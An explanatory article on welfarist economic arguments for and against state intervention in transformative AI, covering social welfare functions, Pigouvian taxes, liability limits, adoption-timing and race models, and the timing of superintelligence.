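# Welfarist principles for justifying state intervention in transformative technology

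## Welfarism and its test for state action

Welfarism is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off individuals are in it. A welfarist government would decide whether to tax, slow, license, forbid or fund a technology solely by comparing how people's lives would go under each choice. This standard matters most for transformative technologies, which people expect to change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, because their gains and losses are large and often fall on different people. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current candidate. Economists and philosophers developed most of the theory for subjects such as income tax, air pollution and road safety, and some parts of it fit AI better than others.

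### Welfarism and utilitarianism

Welfare, or well-being, means how well a person's life goes for that person. In *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen (1979) defined welfarism as the view that one can judge a state of affairs entirely by the goodness of the utilities in it, "utility" being the economists' word for welfare. If two outcomes leave every person exactly as well off, a welfarist ranks them as equal, even if the state broke a promise in reaching one of them. On this view, promises, rights and fair procedures matter to the extent that they make lives go better, which they usually do. Welfarism still conflicts, for instance, with the belief that wrongdoers should suffer even when their suffering helps nobody (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*).

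Utilitarianism is a kind of welfarism that adds up people's welfare and prefers the larger total. Sen showed that one can keep welfarism without the adding, for example by judging an outcome by the welfare of its worst-off member. People often credit that criterion to the philosopher John Rawls, but he measured advantage by "primary goods" such as income and liberties, so he was not a welfarist in Sen's sense. A welfarist can therefore share the objection that utilitarianism lets one person's gain offset another's loss.

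The definition also applies only to outcomes, so someone could accept it and still hold that a government may not do certain things, however good the result. The test for state action therefore needs an extra premise, consequentialism, which judges an action by what might follow from it and how good or bad that would be. The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2024) adopts this premise in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, where he treats welfarists as consequentialists.

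What makes a life go well is a separate dispute, with three main answers. On experience accounts, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On preference accounts, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On objective-goods accounts, things such as knowledge and friendship make a life better even for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them. The choice of account can change whether a policy seems justified. If people choose and enjoy a chatbot companion but gradually lose their friends to it, the chatbot may count as good for them on the first two accounts and bad for them on the third. Economists mostly adopted the preference account because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas they can observe choices and put a monetary value on them.

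### The social welfare function

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare levels into one ranking of outcomes. Write wᵢ(x) for the welfare of person i in outcome x, in a population of N people. The function has the general form

W(x) = F(w₁(x), w₂(x), …, w_N(x))

and an outcome with a higher W is better. The main versions differ in what they put for F:

- Sum (utilitarian): W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N.
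- Prioritarian: W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N), where g rises with welfare but less and less steeply, so that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.
- Maximin: W = the lowest of w₁, w₂, …, w_N.

Plain maximin ranks two outcomes as equal if the worst-off person fares the same in both, even if everybody else is far better off in one. Sen describes the usual repair, leximin, which breaks the tie by looking at the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. All these versions are welfarist, including the prioritarian one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* presents the dispute between adding and weighting as one among people who agree that welfare is what counts. All these versions also need a way to compare one person's welfare with another's, and not every economist accepts that there is one.

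An example shows how they differ. A state can allow or block the release of an AI system in a society of 100 people. Ninety would gain a little from cheaper services, and ten would lose their livelihoods.

| Group | Welfare each if blocked | Welfare each if released | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people | 36 | 38 | +180 |
| 10 people | 16 | 6 | −100 |
| Sum for all 100 | 3,400 | 3,480 | +80 |

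The sum rises by 80, so a utilitarian allows the release. Each winner gains 2 and each loser loses 10, but there are nine times as many winners, so the aggregate gain exceeds the aggregate loss. A supporter of maximin considers only the lowest level, which falls from 16 to 6, and so blocks the release. A prioritarian's answer depends on the shape of g. The figures are in units of welfare, so they already account for money doing more for the poor than for the rich. Anyone who wants to block the release because the ten are badly off needs a reason other than this difference in what money does.

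### The test for intervention

Governments do not choose outcomes directly. They choose policies, each of which might lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. Expected welfare handles this by multiplying the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

EW(P) = Σ π_P(x) · W(x)

where π_P(x) is the probability of outcome x under policy P. The welfarist test for state action is then to intervene if expected welfare with the policy exceeds expected welfare without it. (Utilitarians mostly agree on this formula. Prioritarians disagree about whether to apply g to each possible outcome or to each person's expected welfare.)

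Both sides of the comparison are forecasts of what would actually happen. Without the policy, developers still fear lawsuits and customers still avoid bad products, so an analyst can credit the policy only with preventing harm that these pressures would not have prevented. With the policy, the analyst has to consider how officials would run it in practice. That means counting the benefits it delays, the cost of inspectors and compliance staff, and officials' mistakes in both directions, blocking some safe systems and approving some unsafe ones.

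Suppose an unregulated AI system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would reduce welfare by 1,000 units, and a licensing scheme would cut the chance to 4%, after allowing for the dangerous systems that slip through. The scheme saves 60 units in expectation, but delay loses 25 and enforcement loses 10. Officials also have a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a safe system worth 400 units, an expected loss of 20. The scheme passes because the 60 units it saves exceed the 55 it loses. If the chance of wrongful refusal were 7%, the losses would rise to 63 and the scheme would fail. These numbers are invented, but close cases are typically this sensitive, and the rate of official error is often the hardest figure to estimate.

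A welfarist picks whichever option has the highest expected welfare, with no presumption in favour of doing nothing. A licence that improves on inaction may therefore still be unjustified, because a tax, a liability rule or public money for safety research may be better.

### Why economists start from the market

In practice, most economists start with a presumption against intervention. *Why do economists like markets?*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, describes a colleague who responds to every proposed regulation by asking "where's the market failure?" This presumption rests largely on the first welfare theorem, a mathematical result, versions of which Abba Lerner, Oskar Lange and Kenneth Arrow proved between 1934 and 1951.

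The theorem has two main assumptions. No buyer or seller is big enough to move prices, and markets are complete, so everything people care about has a price at which they can trade it. The theorem also needs a mild technical condition, that people would always like a little more of something. Under these conditions, any market equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no available change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

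The proof starts by supposing that some feasible alternative to an equilibrium would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, that person's share of the alternative must cost more than she has to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's share must cost at least what they spend now. The alternative is therefore worth more in total at those prices than everything the economy produces and owns. But firms were already choosing the most valuable production open to them at those prices, so the alternative cannot be feasible.

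Pareto efficiency is a weak standard. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be efficient, because any help for the rest would make the owner worse off. An economy usually has many efficient outcomes, some with far more total welfare than others, and the one the market reaches depends on who owned what at the start. A second theorem, with stricter assumptions, shows that a government can in principle reach any efficient outcome through the market if it first makes the right lump-sum transfers, which are payments that people cannot change by behaving differently. Real governments can make few such transfers. They tax income instead, which discourages some work. In the 1970s, James Mirrlees used a social welfare function to weigh that loss against the gain from redistribution. The second theorem also takes "better off" to mean "has more of what she prefers", so it is less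 useful to welfarists with another account of welfare.

Its assumptions nonetheless became the standard checklist of reasons to intervene. The reasoning is in *GE Analysis* (2025), a set of university lecture slides. If a market economy leaves room for an intervention that would help someone and hurt nobody, then one of the assumptions must have failed. The slides give four ways this can happen, and all have obvious counterparts in AI:

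- Public goods, which people can use without paying. Published safety research helps rival developers who contributed nothing to it.
- Externalities, costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. A release can harm people who never dealt with the developer.
- Market power. Few firms can afford to train the largest models.
- Unequal information. Buyers cannot inspect most of what goes on inside the systems they buy.

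The checklist is incomplete. A failed assumption shows that an improvement might exist, but officials still have to find it and carry it out at a cost below the benefit. A welfarist can also have grounds to intervene when every assumption holds, because an efficient market can leave the worst off in misery that a transfer would relieve at little cost. The welfarist test is therefore wider than asking "Where's the market failure?", which is a good question for someone who cares only about efficiency.

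### The Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks tests

A change passes the Pareto test if it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Hardly anyone objects to this test, but it rarely settles real policy questions, because nearly every decision of any size hurts somebody. In the example of the 100 people, the test favours neither releasing the system nor blocking it, because release would hurt ten people and blocking would deprive the other ninety of their gains. If officials treat the lack of a verdict as a reason to leave things as they are, the result depends on whether the system is already on the market.

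Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to judge more changes without comparing welfare between people. On the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Suppose each of the ninety would pay up to $2,000 for the release and each of the ten would accept it for $15,000. The winners' gains total $180,000 and the losers' losses $150,000, so the release passes. If each winner paid $1,800, each loser would receive $16,200 and everyone would be better off, so the release with payment would be a Pareto improvement. Without payment, the release still passes, but the ten stay at 6.

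In *A Better Calculus for Regulators*, Adler (2017) lists several defences of the version of the test that does not require compensating losers. One is that when a government applies the test to hundreds of decisions, different people lose each time, so nearly everyone may end up ahead over a lifetime. This defence is reasonable for speed limits and building codes but much weaker for a transformative technology, because one decision may determine what a person can earn for the rest of her life, and later decisions may not make up for the loss.

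Cost-benefit analysis applies the Kaldor-Hicks idea by putting a money value on what each person gains or loses and adding up the values. Since 1981, presidential orders have required US executive agencies to do this for major rules where the statute allows it. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews those rules, defends the practice in *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2021) as a guard against decisions based on hopes, guesses or political pressure, but calls it an imperfect proxy for welfare. He also concedes that the advance estimates sometimes rest on guesswork. Regulators would face the same problem with any welfare calculation.

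Whether they should make the move is still in dispute. Hemel (2025) argues that a sound standard counts either both the costs and the benefits of redistribution or neither, so the two consistent choices are a full welfare standard and traditional cost-benefit analysis. In his view, the choice between them depends heavily on politics, including who answers to voters and how a constitution divides power.

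### From money to welfare

Money is a poor measure of welfare mainly because an extra dollar adds less welfare as people get richer. In Adler's example, $10,000 adds less to a millionaire's welfare than to that of someone on an average income. The size of the difference depends on the curvature, the rate at which the welfare from extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. A common assumption is that welfare grows with the logarithm of consumption, which corresponds to a curvature of 1. On that assumption, raising a person's annual consumption from $40,000 to $50,000 adds about 22 times as much welfare as raising it from $1,000,000 to $1,010,000.

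Diminishing returns give even a utilitarian a reason to favour the poor. Sen illustrates this with a cake to be divided among several people. Total welfare is highest when one more crumb would do each person equal good. If everyone gets the same welfare from the same amount of cake, this happens when the slices are equal. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because equal slices no longer maximise total welfare once people differ in how much welfare they get from cake.

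Governments can correct cost-benefit analysis by giving extra weight to poorer people's gains and losses, and the British Treasury's *Green Book* has generally told officials to do so. Adler warns that these weights only approximate a social welfare function, and do so less accurately when a policy greatly changes people's incomes or health. Policies on transformative technology are likely to cause such large changes, so there is more reason to calculate welfare directly for them than for ordinary regulation.

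Analysts also need to put a price on risks to life to weigh them against other costs. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. If people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million, because 10,000 of them would together pay that much for a measure that prevents one death among them on average. At that value, a testing rule for medical AI that costs $500 million and should prevent 60 deaths would pass, since its benefits would be worth $600 million. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people and does not represent what a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

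It also reflects what people can afford. A poorer worker who values her life just as much might pay only $300 for the same cut in risk, which implies a value of $3 million. Agencies can avoid assigning lower values to poorer people's lives by using one average figure for everybody, but conventional analysis still ignores whether the rich or the poor pay for safety. In Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), an article about his latest book, Adler argues that protection from lethal risks should not depend on what a person can pay, and that regulators should score rules that reduce those risks by their effect on lifetime welfare.

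Timing needs similar care. Analysts discount later benefits, meaning that they count a dollar in the future as less than a dollar today. At 3% a year, $1 million in fifty years is worth about $228,000 now; at 7% it is worth about $34,000. A standard formula splits the rate into two parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + curvature × growth rate of consumption

The second part, for growth, follows from diminishing returns. If people in fifty years will be richer, an extra dollar will do less for them. Pure time preference counts welfare for less just because it comes later, which is hard to reconcile with welfarism, on which lives matter equally whenever they are lived. The growth part assumes that future people will be rich, but the survivors of a disaster large enough to wreck the economy would be poor, so each dollar they lost could matter more than a dollar does today.

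## The case for intervention: costs that developers do not bear

The main welfarist argument for intervention is that the people who decide how fast to develop a technology bear only a small part of the harm it may do. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the argument its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He distinguished the private cost of an activity, which falls on whoever carries it out, from its social cost, which also includes the harm to everyone else. His examples included a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the line. If the company does not have to pay for the burnt trees, it will run more trains than it would if it owned the woods.

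### A developer that rushes

Suppose an AI developer would gain 10 by skipping several months of safety tests. Skipping them creates a 1% chance of an accident that causes a public loss of 5,000, of which the developer bears a thousandth. Its own expected loss is 1% of 5, or 0.05, so it expects a net gain of 9.95 and skips the tests. But the expected loss to everyone is 50, so the total expected effect is a net loss of 40. The developer may make this choice without malice and even if it knows the risk is 1%.

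Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm that falls on others, which here is 49.95 in expectation. A developer facing that tax would lose 40 by rushing, the same as society would lose, so it would run the tests. Another developer that stood to gain 60 from the same rush would pay the tax and go ahead, raising expected welfare by 10, whereas a ban would stop both developers.

The tax works best if it varies with the risk. Suppose the first developer could spend 4 on safeguards that cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall to 5, and rushing with the safeguards would leave society as a whole 1 better off. The developer would buy the safeguards if the tax fell with the risk, but a flat charge on early release would give it no reason to. The regulator therefore needs to estimate how dangerous each release is, and it may not have a good estimate for a new technology.

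### Why lawsuits do not close the gap

Liability could in principle have the same effect without requiring officials to estimate the 1% in advance. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss whenever an accident happened, it would expect to pay 50.

But a company cannot pay out more than it has. If this one has assets of 200, its expected loss is at most 1% of 200, or 2, and it still comes out 8 ahead. The threat of a lawsuit would deter it from rushing only if it had more than 1,000 to lose. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available for damages, but only to what insurers can pay. In the worst accidents there may be no victims left to sue and no court to hear them, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives the developer no reason for caution beyond its own wish to survive.

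Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to liability. He finds that it brings firms closer to the socially best choices than a tax does, even though the penalty in his model cannot exceed the surplus that the technology produces. This is partly because he lets the regulator tax only technologies with proven harms, on the grounds that taxing unproven ones would be politically difficult. By contrast, a firm that expects to be liable also takes account of harms that may come to light later. If the regulator can also tax expected harm, a tax can achieve the best outcome too, given a further assumption about how research effort turns into progress.

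He also assumes that the harm never exceeds the output of a technology that has advanced twice, so the cap on penalties leaves out only a modest part of the harm. In the rushing example, however, the loss is 500 times the gain. His result is a good argument for using liability against ordinary harms, but it gives little reason to rely on liability against a catastrophe.

### Learning whether the technology is dangerous

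The rushing example assumes that the risk is known and the decision is final. In practice, a government can often wait and learn more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the choice of whether to wait.

The model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have harmful uses. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some of these sectors cannot switch back. One example is a school system that has come to depend on chatbots and cannot remove them after learning that they harm students. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

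A sector should switch when the gain from switching now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the size of the loss. A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers net damage of δ − α for each unit of Q_N. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate gives the present value of this growing loss over all future years.

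Optimal adoption is gradual because μ, the estimated probability of a disaster, falls over time. Sectors where the damage would be small should switch first, and the more dangerous ones should wait until a disaster looks unlikely. If every sector switched at once, many would be unable to switch back when a disaster came. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so this caution comes entirely from the irreversible damage.

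Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50% chance of getting stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Share switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Share switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
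|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

These dates depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. For instance, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, because they wanted to include lesser disasters.

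The last two columns show that, surprisingly, a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. A more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth in the technology also means faster growth in the damage in a stuck sector. At 2.6% growth, the future years of net damage add up to about 71 times the first year's, and at 3.8% they add up to 500 times. The benefits grow as well, but most of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. In the early years, faster growth can instead call for faster adoption, as it does at year 20, because a larger lead over the old technology makes switching more attractive.

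The result would weaken if damage did not grow with the technology's power. The abstract of the journal version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), limits the claim to cases where damages are large and proportional to the new technology's productivity. That condition seems reasonable for cyberattacks and disinformation, but it fits less well where a better system also makes fewer mistakes.

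### Why one tax rate is generally not enough

Private firms in this model make the same calculation with a smaller δ, because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the gap by setting private damage at the square root of social damage, so a firm in a sector facing damage of 4 counts only 2. With 2.6% growth, 92% of sectors would have switched by year 30, although only 29% should have.

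A tax on use can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. It should equal the expected damage that the firm leaves out:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

where γ is the private damage. The tax rises as the technology becomes more powerful and falls as the danger looks less likely.

A single tax rate for all sectors has a drawback: it cannot change the order in which they switch. Suppose a hospital's use of the technology would do damage of 2, all borne by the hospital, while a social media platform's use would do damage of 5, of which the platform would bear only 1. On the figures above, without any tax, the hospital switches at the right time, after about 29 years, but the platform switches after about 18 years when it should wait about 43. Any common tax heavy enough to delay the platform also delays the hospital, and the platform still switches first. With separate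 rates, the hospital would pay nothing, and the platform would face a tax of about 140% of its output at the start and 38% by year 30.

A common tax rate, adjusted over time, is enough only if the sectors with the most to lose privately are also those that would do the most social damage. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low social damage may use the technology freely and the rest must wait until a set date. This requires less information than a separate tax for each sector, although officials still have to judge which sectors are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining the sandbox with a common tax generally works better than either policy alone.

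### Whether people can learn without using it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, even if no sector has adopted the technology. They chose this assumption mainly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harms only through real use, and wider use reveals them sooner.

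In a two-period example, a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3 per period. On average it loses 0.05 per period, so a government that could not learn whether the technology is harmful would not allow it.

Now suppose that releasing the technology everywhere for one period would show whether it does the damage, and that the government could then withdraw it. The release loses 0.05 in the first period. In the second, there is a 65% chance that the technology has proved safe and brings a benefit of 1. Full release is therefore worth 0.60, and the government should speed it up to learn whether the technology is safe. If laboratory tests would reveal the same thing, the government should wait for them, because early use loses 0.05 and reveals nothing more.

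Some caution is again justified if nobody can withdraw the technology once it is released. Full release then loses 0.10 over the two periods, while a trial in half the economy is still worth 0.10, because it has a fair chance of exposing the damage before the rest of the economy adopts the technology irreversibly. Gans finds more generally that when release is irreversible and learning requires use, a government that starts out optimistic should slow down, while one that is moderately pessimistic may have reason to begin a limited release.

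Which model fits depends on the harm. Gans points out that a laboratory can detect a technology's direct effects but may miss those that depend on how people adapt to it. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. For harms like this, delaying release may reveal little. For a catastrophe, learning by doing works poorly because the release that reveals the danger may also cause the disaster. Gans assumes that the government always survives the first period and can act on what it has learned.

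### Races between developers

Competition between developers can make matters worse, even when they would suffer badly in a catastrophe themselves. The figures in this table are invented, but they follow the structure of the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). Two developers compete for a prize worth 50, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If either rushes, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, a developer that rushes alone has a 90% chance of winning; if both or neither rush, each has an even chance. The first number in each cell is developer A's expected payoff and the second is developer B's.

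| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 25, 25 | −5.5, 30.5 |
| A rushes | 30.5, −5.5 | 12.5, 12.5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 12.5 each, although each would have got 25 if both had taken care. A tax of more than 18 on rushing would make care the better choice for each, and neither would pay it. This is an unusually strong case for intervention, since even the developers gain from the tax. The table also leaves out everybody else, who would suffer in a catastrophe but has no chance at the prize.

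A higher risk does not necessarily end the race. If rushing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, each developer would expect to lose 6.25 when both rushed, while a developer that took care as its rival rushed would expect to lose 21.25, because it would face the same risk of catastrophe with little hope of the prize. But at this level of risk, neither would want to rush if it trusted the other to take care. An agreement that each could verify might be enough to stop the race, whereas at 10% the developers need a penalty for breaking the agreement.

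Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a richer version of the problem, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. They find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. This would also help explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since they may want a rule that slows their rivals too.

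The models differ on how many competitors are dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and raises the risk. In Polborn's earlier model, the worst number is typically two, because in a larger field a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. That model leaves out the choice between spending on speed and spending on safety, since the only downside of restraint in it is a weaker product. The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues seems closer to the position of AI companies, which have to divide staff and computing power between speed and safety. Neither model is a strong enough basis for a competition authority to approve a merger.

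Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk changes direction at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms put enough of those resources into safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make a small field of developers less safe.

Racing also undermines the argument for waiting. A government in Acemoglu and Lensman's model gains by delaying because it learns in the meantime, but a developer that waits may lose the prize. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China as players who each want to move before the other. Both are speeding up, although standard investment theory predicts that they would delay under so much uncertainty.

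### Safety research and the direction of research

The same gap between private and social value affects research. Published safety findings are a public good, and developers pay for too few of them. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behaviour costs 10 to develop and is worth 50 in total: 4 to each of five developers and 30 to the public. No developer will pay 10 for something worth 4 to it, so nobody develops the method. A subsidy of just over 6 would make it worthwhile for one developer to proceed. In a race the subsidy may have to be larger, because the researchers could otherwise work on speed and publication helps rivals.

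The subsidy should normally depend on publication. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer determines the risk for everybody, so a method that only the most careful firm uses would do little good. How much governments should spend in total depends on what people would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that people would give up more than a year's GDP per person to avoid a 1% risk of death.

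A government can also try to influence which technologies researchers work on. One of Gans's examples in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* is nuclear power. After the Second World War, heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run than light-water reactors and probably safer. But light-water reactors were used in nuclear submarines, private companies then invested in the design for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind. By the time safety concerns became serious, switching was expensive. The example suggests that a government able to steer research towards a safer design could also steer it towards a worse one.

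In Gans's model, scientists choose which of two designs to work on. They compare the average chance of success for each design and ignore how much their own work would add to it, so too many tend to choose the one that is ahead. When they also ignore possible harms, they may put too little work into the safer design.

Gans finds that a government should sometimes put more research into a harmful leading design than into its rival. Suppose each advance adds 10 to a design's output and the leading design does harm of 15. After one advance the leading design does more harm than good, but after a second its output is 20 and it becomes worth using. If the rival is untested and has more than a one-in-three chance of the same harm, the leading design should get more than half the scientists.

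This conclusion depends on the harm staying at 15 as the technology improves. If damage grows with power, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a second advance could make the harmful design even worse. The argument therefore applies better to a polluting engine than to an AI system whose danger comes from its abilities.

Gans also finds that a ban on research always does worse than a ban on use, because under a research ban people can keep using the harmful version that already exists. But all the harm in his model comes from use. If an experiment could itself cause a disaster, a ban on use would not prevent it.

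Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public AI project can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

### Markets in which AI systems act for people

The harms discussed so far fall on people outside the transaction or on the developers themselves. AI may also weaken the usual reason for trusting markets to serve their participants, which is the first welfare theorem. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) points out that, besides its assumptions about prices, the theorem assumes that people choose for themselves, with preferences that nobody else has shaped, and that machines are only tools.

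His preprint restates the theorem for an economy in which AI systems may do more. A system can be a tool, a delegate that chooses for someone else, or a participant whose own welfare counts. He does not claim that any present system belongs to the last group. Some of his seven conditions are familiar, such as the requirement that no participant can move prices. The newer ones are that:

- society settles whose welfare counts before trading begins;
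- prices or rules cover the rights on which people's freedom to choose depends;
- AI delegates serve the welfare of the people they act for, or prices and penalties correct the difference;
- nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing a rule against it;
- buyers can verify where a product came from, how good it is and who is liable for it.

If all seven hold, the market outcome is efficient, and the proof is the classical one applied to a longer list of goods.

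Suppose an AI assistant shops for its owner by choosing the purchase with the highest score, and it learned the scores from imperfect feedback. Let D be a purchase's score minus the welfare it gives the owner. Because the assistant chooses the highest score, D must be larger for its choice than for the best purchase by at least the amount of welfare the owner loses. The loss therefore cannot exceed twice the largest absolute value of D. If the score is never wrong by more than 3 units of welfare, the owner loses at most 6. In this setting, a regulator could limit the loss by auditing the assistant's score, without knowing which purchase would have been best.

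Manipulation is harder to contain. A company may offer a cheap AI service that also shapes what its users want. Even if the market for the service clears and every user chooses it freely, users may end up worse off. On the simplest preference account of welfare, it is unclear whether they have lost anything, since they get what they now want. Perrier avoids this problem by giving less weight to satisfying manipulated desires than to satisfying desires people formed themselves. Someone who rejects that view will see less reason to intervene.

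Perrier accepts that these are versions of known market failures and argues that AI makes them more common and much larger. He does not estimate their size. As with the original theorem, a failed condition shows only that an improvement might exist.

### What the case needs to be true

In the rushing example, intervention is justified only if the chance of an accident is above 0.2%, because below that the gain of 10 exceeds the expected loss. People who agree about everything else can disagree about the tax if one thinks the risk is 1% and the other 0.1%. The gain must also include every benefit of speed. If earlier release would save patients who gain 45 from it and pay nothing, the total effect changes from minus 40 to plus 5, and a tax set without counting those patients would do harm.

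The policy must also reduce the risk rather than shift it to another developer. If the developer runs its tests but a rival abroad rushes instead, the expected loss is still 40. If the chance of this is 90%, the tax has an expected benefit of 4, minus the cost of collecting it. Pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI advances, has the same problem if it covers only some developers. In Polborn's model, a rule that does not cover the most reckless developer does not lower the risk at all.

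## The case for restraint: the cost of delay and government error

A welfarist can accept the test for intervention and still think that governments should seldom slow a technology down. In the rushing example, a useful tax became harmful once the patients who would gain 45 from an early release were included. Supporters of restraint argue that such benefits are often large and easy to overlook, and that officials who try to prevent one harm frequently cause a bigger one.

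### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. If AI could soon prevent many of those deaths, each day of delay would lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out what this implies for superintelligence, usually understood as AI far more capable than any person. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make.

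His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

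(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom also allows for a change in the quality of life. Write L₀ and L₁ for remaining life expectancy without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of each year. The launch is then worth the risk when

x < 1 − (q₀ × L₀)/(q₁ × L₁)

The limit is so high mainly because he assumes a cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%, or 67% if each year were also twice as good. Even 33% is more than three times the median estimate of existential risk in the survey that Acemoglu and Lensman used.

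### How long to wait for safety research

Few people propose never building superintelligence, and waiting may make it safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people face a constant 2.5% risk of dying each year before launch, and safety research cuts the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the launch risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, and half of them would have survived a launch, so the delay loses 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. It becomes less so as the risk falls, because a tenth of a smaller risk is a smaller gain, and because more of the people who die while waiting would have survived. On these assumptions, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

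(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The result in this case is 18.6%. A launch risk of 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and one of 20% takes eight months. The table shows the best delay in other cases.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
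|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch makes sense when safety research is either very slow or very fast, because in the first case people die during the delay while the risk barely falls, and in the second the research is soon finished. Long delays make sense when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

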